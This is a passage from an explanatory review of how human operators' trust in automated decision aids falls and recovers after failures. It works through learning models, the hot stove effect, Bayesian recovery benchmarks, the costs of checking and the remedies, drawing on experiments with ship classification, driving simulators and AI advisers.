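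Studies also use different standards for recovery. Suppose an operator with the ship operator's two learning rates starts with a belief of 80% and then sees 40 perfect cases, 40 at 50% reliability and another 80 perfect ones. The estimate would be 88% before the failure, 63% at the end of it and 87% after the recovery. A researcher who compared the first and last figures would report that perceived reliability had recovered. But the final estimate would be 13 points below the aid's current reliability and about 10 points below the 98% the operator would have reached without the failure. The X-ray experiment could not measure this second gap because every participant experienced the imperfect phase. Violette and colleagues included people who saw only successes or corrected failures, and found that an uncorrected failure still left a gap after two good attempts.

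The robot study's betting scores are also too coarse to reveal some gaps in perceived reliability that the vessel slider would register.

The failures also differed greatly. Each robot viewer saw at most one failure, could see what had gone wrong, and could see in the later videos that it did not happen again. In the vessel drop experiment, participants saw a dozen or more mistakes during the drop, with no visible cause, and nobody told them that anything had been fixed. When the aid improved, they could tell only from how often it was right, and it still made occasional mistakes.

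These differences could account for the conflicting results even if people learn in the same way in every task. To separate them, researchers could restore a failed aid to 90% reliability for one group and 100% for another, ask both for percentage estimates, and compare each with a group whose aid had worked at that level throughout. If people give failures extra weight, both groups at 90% should settle on estimates that are too low, even the one whose aid never had a bad spell. If only the bad spell matters, the comparison groups should be accurate, except that the 100% limit on estimates pulls them down.

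## Why evidence of recovery may not correct the estimate

Learning rules such as the delta rule don't apply to outcomes that the operator never sees. An aid can work well for hundreds of cases without its operator finding out, because nobody reveals the right answers or because the operator has stopped consulting it. Even an operator who sees all of these successes may doubt that they will continue.

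### Improvement without feedback

In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) had 98 people, mostly from a university participant pool, judge online whether images contained more blue or more orange squares. The task was hard because the colours were split 51 to 49 and each image stayed on screen for 1.2 seconds. An aid recommended an answer before each image. Over six blocks of 50 images, its reliability rose in ten-point steps from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants knew that the aid's accuracy could vary but never learned which answers were right. After every ten images, they rated their agreement with the statement "I can trust the automated detection system" from 0 to 100.

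Trust fell in both groups. It fell after a delay in the group whose aid was getting worse, and steadily in the group whose aid improved from guessing to perfect accuracy.

A second experiment gave 49 new people an aid that started at 70% reliability, reached 100% in the fourth block and stayed there. Their trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues concluded that trust follows an improving aid only if the aid is reasonably reliable when people first use it. The comparison with the group whose aid started at 50% is weaker than it looks, because the researchers recruited the 70% group separately instead of assigning people to it at random. The 70% group also had 150 images with a perfect aid, while the other group had 50. And it trusted its aid less in the first block, although the aid was more reliable, so its trust had more room to rise.

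One explanation is that participants could hardly see the improvement. Without feedback, their only evidence was how often the aid agreed with them. If the aid is right with probability *r*, the participant alone is right with probability *s*, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

½ + 2(*r* − ½)(*s* − ½).

Suppose a participant is right 65% of the time alone. If the aid's accuracy rises from 50% to 100%, the participant's agreement with it rises only from 50% to 65%. Someone who treats each disagreement as the aid's mistake would estimate a perfect aid's accuracy at 65%. If they had expected 80%, their opinion of the aid could fall throughout the session. This would explain the decline without any lasting damage from the early failures, but only if people started with fairly high expectations.

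The researchers' laboratory offered a different explanation on a Dalhousie University blog. People whose aid was bad at first may have quickly learned that its advice wasn't worth considering, and then checked less and less whether it had improved. But their accuracy rose as the aid improved, by more than practice could explain, so they must have followed some of its advice.

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) measured this directly in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*. They analysed 80 people who did the same task, again without feedback, but gave their own answer before seeing the aid's. When the two answers differed, people with an improving aid switched to its answer more often as the session went on, and people with a declining aid switched less often. Both trends were weak and neither was significant alone, but the difference between them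 was significant.

People could switch to a better aid's answers more often without having a higher opinion of the aid. If an aid's answers are random, they often differ from those of people who are right and fairly confident, whereas a perfect aid's answers differ from theirs only when they are wrong, which is probably when they are least confident.

Trust in this experiment stayed flat in both groups. The earlier decline did not reappear in this very similar task, so it is weak evidence. However, trust did not rise in either experiment while an aid improved from 50% to 100%.

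### Improvement with feedback

If hidden answers were the only obstacle, revealing them should make trust follow reliability. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence in Dynamically Reliable Automation*, told 80 online participants the true answer after every image. The aid again went from 50% to 100% or the reverse. Trust did not change significantly over the session in either group, and it was higher throughout in the group that began with the perfect aid. (One sentence in their discussion has trust decreasing in both groups, but their results, abstract and conclusion all describe stable trust.)

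In the experiment, people whose aid started badly reported less trust overall than people whose aid started well. Both aids were right 75% of the time, and only the order of their right and wrong answers differed. Slow learning can't produce this result. An operator who starts with an estimate of 75% and follows the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.02 would end at about 94% with the improving aid and about 56% with the declining one.

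Holland and Neyedli suggest that people who start with a reliable aid judge it early and then become less critical. A lasting first impression would fit the results for both groups. It fits poorly with the vessel experiments, where recent outcomes had extra influence, but participants in those experiments gave a probability after every case. A person can know that an aid has just been right 50 times in a row and still not agree that they "can trust" it, given how it performed at first. Neither the experiment without feedback nor the one with it measured how often participants thought the aid was right, so neither shows that perceived reliability stayed low.

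Feedback changes opinions in other tasks. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that trust generally rose over time when people could see an AI performing accurately, although it dropped after following the AI had made their answer worse. In *How Can I Trust You?*, a driving study with groups of 20, trust fell after the automation's first failure. It was already rising ten seconds after the second failure ended, in a task where drivers can see for themselves that the car is steering properly again.

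### Outcomes that leave the estimate unchanged

People who see an outcome may also leave their estimate unchanged. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each. After every trial, they learned whether the AI had been right, even if they had not used its answer, and reported how likely they thought it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of trials, the reported belief did not change.

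Some people never changed their estimate in 30 trials, even though the outcomes they saw were at least as surprising as those everyone else saw. Their estimates differed from the AI's actual accuracy by an average of 29.5 points at both the start and the end of a task. Among people who revised at least once, the average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1.

People were more likely to revise their estimate when the outcome was further from what they expected, so a mistake by a good aid prompts revision more often than a success does. Someone who believes an aid is 78% reliable is 22 points away from a success and 78 points away from a mistake. A rough calculation from the effect that Biswas and colleagues estimated, with everything else at its average, suggests that this person would revise after about 26% of successes and 43% of mistakes. If each revision closes the same fraction of the gap,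 mistakes get about 1.6 times the weight of successes, the same ratio that reproduced the ship operator's fall and partial recovery. An operator could therefore underestimate a recovered aid indefinitely because ordinary successes are often too unsurprising to prompt a revision.

That depends on people's beliefs staying the same when their answers do. Biswas and colleagues warn that an unchanged answer may hide a small change in belief, or may come from rounding or fatigue. An operator whose belief rises from 78% to 80% over several successes, and who only then moves the slider, has not lost the evidence from those successes.

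### Disuse and the hot stove effect

With many systems, an operator can see how well the automation performs only while using it. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, give the example of a photocopier's automatic sorter. An air traffic controller, by contrast, can watch how the radar performs even when rejecting its information.

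If a bad spell makes an operator stop using a system like the sorter, the operator will not see its later successes. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. They proposed it to explain why people and organisations can seem averse to risk and change when they are not. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that people keep choosing what they think is good, so they discover when they have overestimated it, but they do not discover when they have underestimated something they avoid because they think it is bad.

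The effect can bias a group even if everyone counts the aid's successes and failures correctly. Suppose 1,000 operators each try an aid for ten cases. The aid is right 80% of the time, and each operator working alone is right 75% of the time. Each operator uses the aid's success rate so far as an estimate of its reliability, and keeps using the aid only if that estimate is above 75%.

| Aid's record in ten cases | Operators | Average estimate after ten cases | Estimate much later |
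|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more right | 678 | 87% | 80% |
| 7 or fewer right | 322 | 65% | 65% |
| All operators | 1,000 | 80% | 75% |

After ten cases, the average estimate is exactly right. The lucky operators then carry on until their estimates come down to 80%, while the unlucky ones stop and keep theirs. The average ends up five points too low. (Some of the lucky operators would also hit a bad run later and stop, which would lower it further.)

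How much error remains after a failure depends on the operator's own skill. Suppose that operators in the ship case see the aid's outcomes only while they use it, and stop using it once they think they can do better alone. An operator who classifies 70% of ships correctly stops when their estimate of the aid's reliability drops just below 70%, and the estimate stays there because they no longer see its outcomes. When the aid returns to 90%, this operator underestimates it by 20 points. An operator who is right 82% of the time stops sooner and ends up underestimating the aid by only about 8 points. One who is right 55% of the time never stops, because the estimate falls no lower than 62%, and so sees the whole recovery.

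A bias can arise even when people don't give up an option completely. Denrell extends the theory to people who sample an option less when they think it is worse. At a learning rate of 0.02, an operator who consults the aid in one case out of ten would need about 340 cases to halve an underestimate.

The estimate of an unused aid may not stay frozen, either. In Gao and Lee's model, belief *B* about the automation's capability moves towards the true capability while the operator can observe it. When the operator can't, it drifts back towards the initial belief *B*₀:

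new *B* = old *B* + *b*₀(*B*₀ − old *B*).

With *b*₀ = 0.01, an operator whose estimate began at 86% and who stopped using the aid at 70% would drift back to 78% after 69 cases, without seeing any new evidence. In practice, they would start using the aid again long before then. An operator whose initial estimate was low would not recover this way. The drift is an assumption of the model, but it is a reasonable guess about how a bad experience fades.

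### Has anyone tested it with automation?

The closest work on machines is mathematical. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan model a decision maker who supervises a machine on high-stakes tasks, such as deciding whether a patient needs a biopsy. The decision maker can learn whether the machine was right only by acting. If the machine recommends a biopsy and the doctor decides against it, nobody finds out who was right.

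They show that, under some conditions, the decision maker never determines whether the machine is better, and keeps overruling it regularly without ever ignoring it completely. The decision maker can also end up wrongly convinced that the machine is better. Missing outcomes can therefore preserve either an overestimate or an underestimate, depending on which are missing.

Experiments on the hot stove effect have mostly used simple choices. In *The road not taken* (Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues, 2026), people drew balls from two bags with identical contents, after a first round designed to make one bag seem better. They then chose freely between the bags and saw only what came out of the one they chose. The false impression did not last when the draws could win money, but it persisted in both choices and estimates when the aim was to avoid something unpleasant. Supervising a safety system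 is more like avoiding something unpleasant, since the aim is for nothing to go wrong. However, the experiment did not test how people judge an adviser that has failed and recovered.

Lee and See suggest a hot stove explanation for the pasteurisation plant results: operators on manual control could not see how well the automatic controller would have done. A direct test would put two groups through the same failure and recovery, showing one group every outcome and the other only the outcomes of advice it had accepted. No such experiment with automation seems to exist.

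The first step of the trap is also less certain than it sounds. Lin's *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion* tested the common claim that people lose confidence in an algorithm after its errors faster than they lose confidence in themselves after their own. It found the opposite in 221,000 insulin-dosing decisions. Patients with diabetes have good reason to keep using a tool that usually helps them, and people who keep using a system after an error continue to see its successes.

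Disuse also can't explain the lasting underestimate in the vessel experiments, because participants saw every outcome. They might have paid less attention to the outcome after rejecting the advice, but evidence from Biswas and colleagues suggests otherwise. Their participants changed their reported belief in 33% of the trials in which they had not used the AI and 30% of those in which they had.

### How many good outcomes should be enough

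An operator who sees every outcome still has to decide when a run of successes means the aid has recovered. Suppose an ideal observer knows that the aid is right 90% of the time when it is working and a fraction *q* of the time when it is failing. By Bayes' rule, each success multiplies the odds that the aid is working by 0.9/*q*, and each mistake multiplies them by 0.1/(1 − *q*). If the failing aid is right half the time, a success multiplies the odds by 1.8 and a mistake divides them by five.

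It is easier to add logarithms, as de Véricourt and Gurkan do for beliefs about a machine. Once the aid is back at 90%, each outcome adds an average of

0.9 ln(0.9/*q*) + 0.1 ln[0.1/(1 − *q*)]

to the log-odds. For *q* = 0.5, that is 0.368. An observer who starts at even odds and wants to reach 19 to 1, or 95% confidence, needs to gain ln 19 ≈ 2.94, which takes about 2.94/0.368 = 8 outcomes. The table gives the same calculation for all three drops in the vessel experiment. Its last column is for an operator who follows the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.02, and whose estimate was correct before a bad spell of 40 cases.

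| Reliability while failing | Successes needed to cancel one mistake | Outcomes until the ideal observer reaches 19 to 1 | Outcomes until slow averaging is within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.4 | 25 | 65 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 8 | 99 |
| 30% | 1.8 | 4 | 119 |

(The exact averages for the ideal observer are slightly higher, at about 26, 9 and 4, because the odds jump with each outcome and usually overshoot 19 to 1.)

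The two columns change in opposite directions as the drop gets larger. Slow averaging takes longer because its estimate has further to rise. The ideal observer recognises recovery sooner because an aid that is right three times in ten will hardly ever produce a string of successes. The comparison is fair because, at 19 to 1, the ideal observer's estimate is also within 3 points of 90% in every row. After a small drop, the observer's doubt lasts longer, but the error is smaller. At even odds between 70% and 90%, the observer's estimate is 80%, only 10 points too low.

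Even odds are a generous starting point, because after 40 bad cases an observer would be fairly sure that the aid was still failing. Starting from 50 to 1 against recovery, it would take about 59, 19 and 9 outcomes to reach 19 to 1 in favour. All three numbers are below the 80 good cases in the vessel experiment, so by the end an observer should no longer have been uncertain about whether the aid was still in its bad state.

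But real operators don't know the two levels in advance. They may accept that the aid has improved and still wonder whether it has fully recovered. Distinguishing 90% from 80% at the same odds of 19 to 1 takes about 80 outcomes, which is the entire recovery period. A careful operator undecided between the two would estimate 85%. This doubt could keep an estimate a few points low for most of the session, but it is unlikely to explain an error of 12 points.

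### When lingering doubt is a good forecast

An aid that has failed once may fail again. Let *h* be the chance, at each case, that a working aid starts to fail, and *g* the chance that a failing one recovers. In the long run, the aid works for a fraction *W* = *g*/(*g* + *h*) of the time. If it is working now, the chance that it will be working *t* cases from now is

*W* + (1 − *W*)(1 − *g* − *h*)^*t*.

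Suppose good spells last 100 cases on average and bad spells 40, so that *h* = 0.01 and *g* = 0.025. These values are roughly what the ship operator might guess after seeing one bad spell of 40 cases and 120 good cases. The aid is right 90% of the time in good spells and 50% in bad ones. The next table compares the ship operator's final estimate of 78% with the correct forecast for different periods, assuming the aid is certainly working now.

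| Period to predict | Correct forecast | Error of an estimate of 78% |
|---|---|---|
| Next case | 89.6% | −11.6 points |
| Next 10 cases | 88.0% | −10.0 points |
| Next 40 cases | 84.6% | −6.6 points |
| Next 100 cases | 81.6% | −3.6 points |
| Next 500 cases | 79.2% | −1.2 points |

The operator's estimate of 78% is badly wrong about the aid's present state but almost exact as a forecast for the next few months of work. A manager deciding whether to renew the software licence should use a figure close to 78%, but the operator should not rely on it when deciding whether to believe the next classification.

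How long the doubt remains reasonable depends on what caused the failure. If a technician has replaced a broken sensor, *h* may be close to zero, and 90% is the right forecast for any period. If fog caused the bad spell, fog will return and may cause another. An operator who knows nothing about the cause has to estimate *h* from a single failure, and one failure in 120 good cases is compatible with anything from frequent relapses to almost none.

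The possibility of relapse also justifies a strong reaction to new mistakes. With the same values of *h* and *g*, an ideal observer would estimate an 89% chance of success on the next case after a long run of successes. One mistake would lower that to 86%, and a second in a row would lower it to 75%. A success after that would raise it to 80%. The observer might seem unfairly harsh on failures, although every step follows from Bayes' rule.

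It is unclear what period a trust rating covers. Rittenberg and colleagues told participants that each block came from a new location, where conditions could affect the aid's accuracy. In the last block, someone in the improving group might reasonably have thought that the aid was doing very well at that location but might do badly at the next. A modest rating would then have been a sensible answer about the aid in general, but the researchers would have recorded it as a failure to follow the aid's reliability.

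This defence is weaker for the vessel experiments, because participants were asked about the next classification. A 1% chance of relapse lowers the correct answer to that question by less than half a percentage point. An estimate of 78% when the aid is known to be working would be justified only if the chance of relapse were 30% at every case, and an aid that relapsed that often would almost never get through 80 cases without failing again.

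## How the estimate affects use and checking

Operators accept or reject an aid's advice based partly on how confident they are in their own answers, as well as on how reliable they think the aid is. In the vessel experiments, Hutchinson and colleagues found that people accepted more advice when their estimate of the aid's reliability exceeded their confidence in their own classification.

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research by De Vries and colleagues in which the difference between trust and self-confidence also strongly predicted whether people gave control to a system. Participants seemed to favour their own abilities over the system's. Low self-confidence can have the opposite effect. *Understanding Is Key* describes operators of the simulated pasteurisation plant who turned to unreliable automation during faults, when they could not manage the plant manually.

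### Overruling a better judge

Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time, but its operator believes the figure is 75%. Working alone, the operator is right 80% of the time, knows this, and so overrules the aid whenever they disagree. If each case has two possible answers and the aid and operator err independently, 100 cases divide as follows.

| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator right | 72 | 8 |
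| Operator wrong | 18 | 2 |

The operator and the aid disagree in 26 cases, and the aid is right in 18 of them. If the operator overrules it each time, they get 8 right instead of 18. Overruling looks sensible to an operator who believes the aid is right 75% of the time, because at that rate the operator would be right in 20 of 35 disagreements.

The total loss is always 10 correct answers per 100 cases, the difference between 90% and 80%. The loss per disagreement depends on how often the operator and the aid are wrong on the same cases. If the operator were wrong on every case where the aid was wrong, they would disagree in only 10 cases, and the aid would be right in all 10. If they were never wrong on the same case, they would disagree in 30, and the aid would be right in 20.

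The size of the estimation error matters only because it determines whether the estimate falls above or below the operator's own accuracy. An estimate of 79% reduces this operator's performance as much as an estimate of 40% does, while an estimate of 81% doesn't reduce it at all.

In practice the effect is less abrupt, because people are surer of some answers than others. Suppose the same operator is right 95% of the time in one third of cases, 80% in another third and 65% in the rest, and can tell which kind each case is. If they estimate the aid's reliability at 75%, they follow it only in the hardest third, and the final answers are right 88.3% of the time. With the correct estimate of 90%, they would also follow it in the middle third and reach 91.7%, which is better than the operator or the aid would do alone. The estimation error therefore lowers accuracy by 3.3 percentage points instead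 of 10. It does harm only in cases where the operator's confidence falls between the aid's perceived and actual reliability.

Operators can do the same harm by misjudging their own accuracy. An operator who is right 80% of the time but feels 92% sure will overrule an aid that is right 90% of the time, even if they know exactly how reliable the aid is.

Operators may also accept advice for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* suggests multiplying the operator's own chance of success by a coefficient γ, which is below 1 for someone who would rather not do the task manually, perhaps because they want to work on another. In the example, the operator would accept advice they think is slightly worse than their own answer if γ were below 0.75/0.80 ≈ 0.94.

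### When estimates and acceptance diverge

Hutchinson and colleagues also found that experience of low reliability made perceived reliability and acceptance diverge. This could happen because an estimate can fall a long way without dropping below the operator's self-confidence, which can also change with practice. Another possible reason is that the two measures draw on different information. Before seeing the next vessel, participants estimated the chance that its classification would be correct. When they decided whether to accept a recommendation, they could compare it with the classification rules.

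Acceptance may fall partly because a less reliable aid agrees with the participant less often. The vessel task has six classes. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the other five, a participant who is right 70% of the time and accepts advice only when it matches their own answer would accept 64% of the advice from an aid that is 90% reliable and 38% from one that is 50% reliable. Acceptance would fall by 26 points even though the participant's opinion of the aid had no influence on any decision. Acceptance when the two disagree is more informative, because only then can the advice change the answer.

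Operators' estimates of an aid's reliability are therefore a poor substitute for a record of how they use it. If a survey shows that operators rate an aid as 70% reliable, a manager cannot tell whether they are rejecting good advice without also knowing how they rate themselves. Operators may also accept most of an aid's advice despite rating it poorly, because they rate their own answers even lower.

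Trust ratings may also fail to predict how much operators use automation. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 military aviators perform four simulated flight tasks at once, with optional automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. Neither the aviators' general tendency to trust technology nor their trust in this system predicted how much they used it. Task type and workload mattered more. Aviators more often handed over constantly changing tasks, such as tracking, and followed more of the system's prompts when their workload was higher. With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of trust.

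*Automated decision aids* (2022) did find a link between trust and how people used an aid's advice. People used advice from a highly reliable aid directly as evidence for their decisions, but treated a less reliable aid mainly as an adviser. The more a person trusted the aid, the more directly they used its advice.

### Good judgement of an aid and good use of it

Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, examined whether people who judge an aid's reliability well also perform better with it. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, they found no evidence that, as an aid changed, the way people adjusted their trust and perceived reliability predicted their performance or their ability to identify the aid's failures.

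This result concerns the sensitivity of people's estimates, not their calibration. Even a fully accurate estimate would help only when it changed the operator's decision. An operator who knows that an aid makes ten mistakes in 100 cases also still has to find out which answers are wrong.

People also tend to use more reliable aids less efficiently. Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people an aid that was 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The 85% and 96% aids improved performance, and the 60% aid did not. But people did almost as well as was possible with the 60% aid's advice, and fell far short of what was possible with the more reliable aids.

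This happened because people gave the advice too little weight, which matters less when the advice is poor. If the two answers are equally likely and an aid is right with probability *r*, a person should multiply the odds in favour of the answer it recommends by *r*/(1 − *r*). That is 1.5 for the 60% aid, 5.7 for the 85% aid and 24 for the 96% aid. Someone who always multiplied the odds by 1.5 would use the 60% aid perfectly but waste most of the evidence from the 96% aid. Underestimating reliability could cause some of this waste. Someone who believes that a 96% aid is 84% reliable would multiply the odds by about 5 instead of 24.

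### Easy and difficult cases

If operators compare an aid with themselves, good advice should help most when the task is difficult. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports two experiments on this, each with 36 students. The students sorted shapes into circles and ellipses, some easy to tell apart and others close to the boundary between the two. They worked either alone or with an aid that was right 82% or 50% of the time. Each aid had its own avatar, and the students received feedback after every trial.

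In the first experiment, participants worked with one aid, or none, for a whole session. The 82% aid improved accuracy on difficult shapes by only about one percentage point over working alone, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second, the researchers mixed all three conditions at random. The 82% aid clearly improved accuracy on difficult shapes but made no significant difference on easy ones. Advice also took time to process, and participants in the second experiment answered fastest without it.

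In the first experiment, people using the 82% aid were less accurate when its advice was wrong than when it was right. With the 50% aid, there was no clear difference. The researchers interpret this as complacency, meaning that people neglect the evidence in front of them because they rely on the aid. But the pattern does not prove that people relied on the aid too much, since anyone who sensibly follows an 82% aid on hard cases will sometimes follow wrong advice.

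The experiment may also understate how far wrong advice can mislead people. The researchers excluded four of the 36 students for not being engaged in the task. These four were wrong more than half the time when the 82% aid gave bad advice on difficult shapes, and some of them may have been the students who followed the aid most.

People's beliefs about a task's difficulty can matter as much as its actual difficulty. The same paper cites a visual search study by Schwark and colleagues, in which people used an aid more when the task was labelled difficult, regardless of how difficult it really was. When the tasks labelled difficult also carried larger rewards, people relied more on themselves.

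### Temporary failures in a driving simulator

With a self-driving car, reliance means leaving the automation on and looking away from the road. *How Can I Trust You?* measured both, along with trust, in 40 drivers who had little or no experience of automated driving. The simulated car kept its lane and speed on a motorway. Drivers could watch YouTube on a tablet and take over whenever they wanted, but they remained responsible for safety. Eight times in each 15-minute drive, the researchers asked them to rate their current trust in the system from 1 to 7. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked.

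The first drive was sunny and the automation worked well. In the second, the researchers added heavy rain, poor visibility and four slight swerves towards the lane marking. They also told drivers that half their payment depended on how well the drive went, although everyone was later paid in full.

| Average per driver | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–7) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
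| Manual takeovers | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Time looking at the tablet | 42% | 27% |

Drivers trusted the system less, used it less and watched the road more in the high-risk drive. It is unclear how much of this was a response to risk itself, because the car's swerves were also evidence that it steered less well. The low-risk drive always came first, but the researchers argue that this cannot explain the result, since trust usually grows with use.

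In the third drive, the automation failed twice, each time swerving strongly into the next lane for about 20 seconds. For half of the drivers, the failures came early in the drive, about 5 km apart. For the others, they came late. The researchers analysed the recovery in the early-failure group. Trust fell at once and then rose over several ratings until it had fully recovered. Drivers also looked at the road more after the failure, but this extra monitoring soon faded, and by the end of the drive they were watching the road about as much as at the start. (One sentence in the paper's conclusion has monitoring decreasing after the failure, but the results describe an increase.)

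Drivers therefore seem to have gone back to the tablet while their trust was still recovering. If so, a trust rating taken shortly after a failure would have made them seem more watchful than they were. The evidence that trust and behaviour recover at different speeds is weak, though. The researchers measured monitoring in one-minute periods and trust at particular moments, and they say their data cannot establish whether the difference is real.

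The timing of the failures made no detectable difference to the loss of trust. Trust fell by 31% of its previous level after an early failure and by 35% after a late one. With 20 drivers in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a drop about 19 percentage points larger after a late failure to one about 12 points larger after an early failure, so timing could still have a sizeable effect in either direction.

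### The cost of each error

Operators who overestimate an aid accept bad advice and miss faults, while those who underestimate it reject good advice and spend time on unnecessary checks. The ship case can show how these losses add up over a failure and recovery. The next table uses the unequal learning rates that reproduced the ship operator's estimates, and smooths out the effect of single outcomes. It assumes that operators see every outcome and, when they disagree with the aid, follow whichever they think is more reliable, themselves or the aid. Losses are measured against always following the one that is actually more reliable.

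| Operator's accuracy alone | Correct answers lost during the 40 bad cases | Correct answers lost in the 80 cases after recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2 | 0 |
| 70% | 5 | 6 |
| 82% | 2 | 6 |

The operator who is right 70% of the time follows the failing aid for about 23 cases too long, then overrules the recovered aid for about 30 cases too long. The most skilled operator abandons the failing aid after about five cases but never returns to it, so loses 8 points of accuracy throughout the recovery. A low estimate after the failure doesn't reduce the least skilled operator's accuracy, because the estimate stays above 55% even at its lowest.

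Every mistake counts equally in these losses. But one missed hostile vessel could easily matter more than six misclassified cargo ships, in which case the errors made during the failure may be the more serious ones.

Ranes and colleagues also found that the aviators' underuse went with lower task scores, by about one point for every 10% less automation use, although using it more did not make the work feel easier. Relying more on a better aid need not make operators careless. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people accepted more of the correct advice from a highly reliable aid than from a less reliable one, but were no worse at rejecting wrong advice.

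### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose that a check costs *c*, a wrong final answer costs *L*, and the check catches a share *d* of the aid's mistakes but wrongly rejects a share *f* of its correct answers. If the aid is right with probability *r*, checking pays when

*L*[*d*(1 − *r*) − *f r*] > *c*.

In the earlier example, a check that consists only of the operator's own opinion has *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.2. With *r* = 0.9, the expression in square brackets is 0.08 − 0.18 = −0.10, so this check does harm even if it takes no time or effort. A useful check must use better evidence than the operator's first answer, such as a new measurement or a call to the ship.

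Suppose a better check takes one minute, catches 80% of mistakes and wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers, and each wrong answer wastes 20 minutes. Checking every case saves time if the aid is less than about 91.5% reliable. An operator who believes that a 96% reliable aid is 84% reliable will check everything and waste about 74 minutes per 100 cases. An operator who believes that an 80% reliable aid is 92% reliable will check nothing and waste about 188 minutes per 100 cases. Both estimates are off by 12 points, but the second wastes more time because 80% is further from 91.5% than 96% is.

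Higher stakes justify more checking, but only up to a limit. Once the aid is more than about 97.6% reliable, this check rejects more correct answers than it catches mistakes. If both kinds of error are equally serious, checking every case then does more harm than good, however high the stakes are.

Operators can do much better by choosing which cases to check. If an operator is right 80% of the time and an aid is right 90% of the time, the aid is wrong in 31% of the cases where they disagree and only 3% of the cases where they agree. Checking all 100 cases would save a net 24 minutes compared with accepting all of the aid's advice, while checking only the 26 disagreements would save about 95 minutes. These figures leave out the time the operator needs to form an independent answer first, and checking only disagreements works less well if the operator and the aid tend to make the same mistakes.

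After a failure, extra checking is worthwhile as long as there is a serious chance that the failure is continuing. If an aid is right 96% of the time when it works and 50% when it fails, then with the same one-minute check, checking every case is worthwhile until the operator is about 90% sure that the aid has recovered. An ideal observer who knew both accuracy rates and started at odds of 50 to 1 against recovery would typically need about 12 outcomes to become that sure. An operator whose estimate takes 100 good cases to recover would keep checking every case long after that. Some of those later checks may still be useful because each one also gives the operator an outcome to learn from, a benefit that the formula for a single case leaves out.

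## What brings the estimate back in line

A remedy that raises trust makes an operator's estimate more accurate only if the estimate was too low. At the end of the ship case, the operator's estimate was 12 points too low, so a reassuring message that raised it by 12 points would have corrected it. During the bad spell, the estimate was 12 points too high, and the same message would have doubled the error.

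*CRiDiT* (2026), a test system that tracks users' trust in an AI alongside the AI's trustworthiness, provides a small example. Extra explanations raised users' trust in 7 of 10 cases, although they did not make the AI's answers more correct. In 4 of the 10 cases, users already trusted the AI too much, and the explanations raised their trust further in 3 of these and brought it closer to the AI's trustworthiness in only 1. Corrections narrowed the gap between trust and trustworthiness in all 6 cases where they were given to users who trusted the AI too much.

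### Stating the aid's reliability

The simplest remedy is to tell operators how reliable the aid is. Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016), in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, examined what happens when that figure is wrong. Their participants did two tasks at once with an aid that was 75% reliable. Depending on the group, the researchers described it as 60%, 75% or 90% reliable. One experiment lasted two days and the other lasted four.

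At first, people expected the reliability they had been told. After the first day, the estimates of those told 90% no longer differed detectably from the true reliability. Those told 60% underestimated it throughout both experiments.

Slow learning alone can't explain this. One group began 15 points too high and the other 15 points too low, and the delta rule would shrink both errors at the same rate. Extra weight on failures would make the low estimates last longer. With the ship operator's two learning rates, estimates of a 75% aid settle at about 65%, so people who started at 60% would rise only slightly, while people who started at 90% would fall past the correct figure and end up too low as well. Barg-Walkow and Rogers did not find that the group that started high ended up too low, even over four days.

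Another possibility is that people generally give answers below what they believe. Suppose the two groups' errors had shrunk to +5 and −5 points, and everyone gave an answer 5 points below what they believed. The first group would appear exactly right, and the second would appear 10 points too low. Estimates from the group that heard the correct figure provide a check, because under either explanation they should also have drifted below 75%.

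The wrong figures made little difference to how people used the aid, and use generally stayed the same or increased with experience. After a failure, a manager might quote a deliberately cautious figure until the aid has a longer record. These results suggest that operators' estimates could stay low well after that. But the low starting beliefs in the vessel drop experiment suggest that people don't always adopt the figure they hear.

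Low expectations can also help operators detect failures. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) varied how reliable people expected the automation to be in simulated air traffic control. People led to expect less were better at detecting its one failure. An employer who understated an aid's reliability to keep operators alert would improve detection but make their estimates less accurate. It might be enough to give the true figure along with the number of failures to expect, such as about ten in 1,000 cases for an aid that is 99% reliable.

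### Showing the reasons for advice

Designers can also help operators judge each recommendation separately, which makes the overall estimate of reliability matter less. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* tested this with 193 people, mostly students. In each of 120 missions, an aid recommended one of two uninhabited vehicles after comparing their travel time, fuel use and chance of discovery. The aid was 65% reliable for some participants and 90% for others. It erred by leaving out an environmental factor, such as a thunderstorm, or miscalculating its effect.

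Half of the participants saw the aid's final scores for each vehicle. The others also saw which factors the aid had included and how much each had changed the score, so they could see directly if it had left out a thunderstorm.

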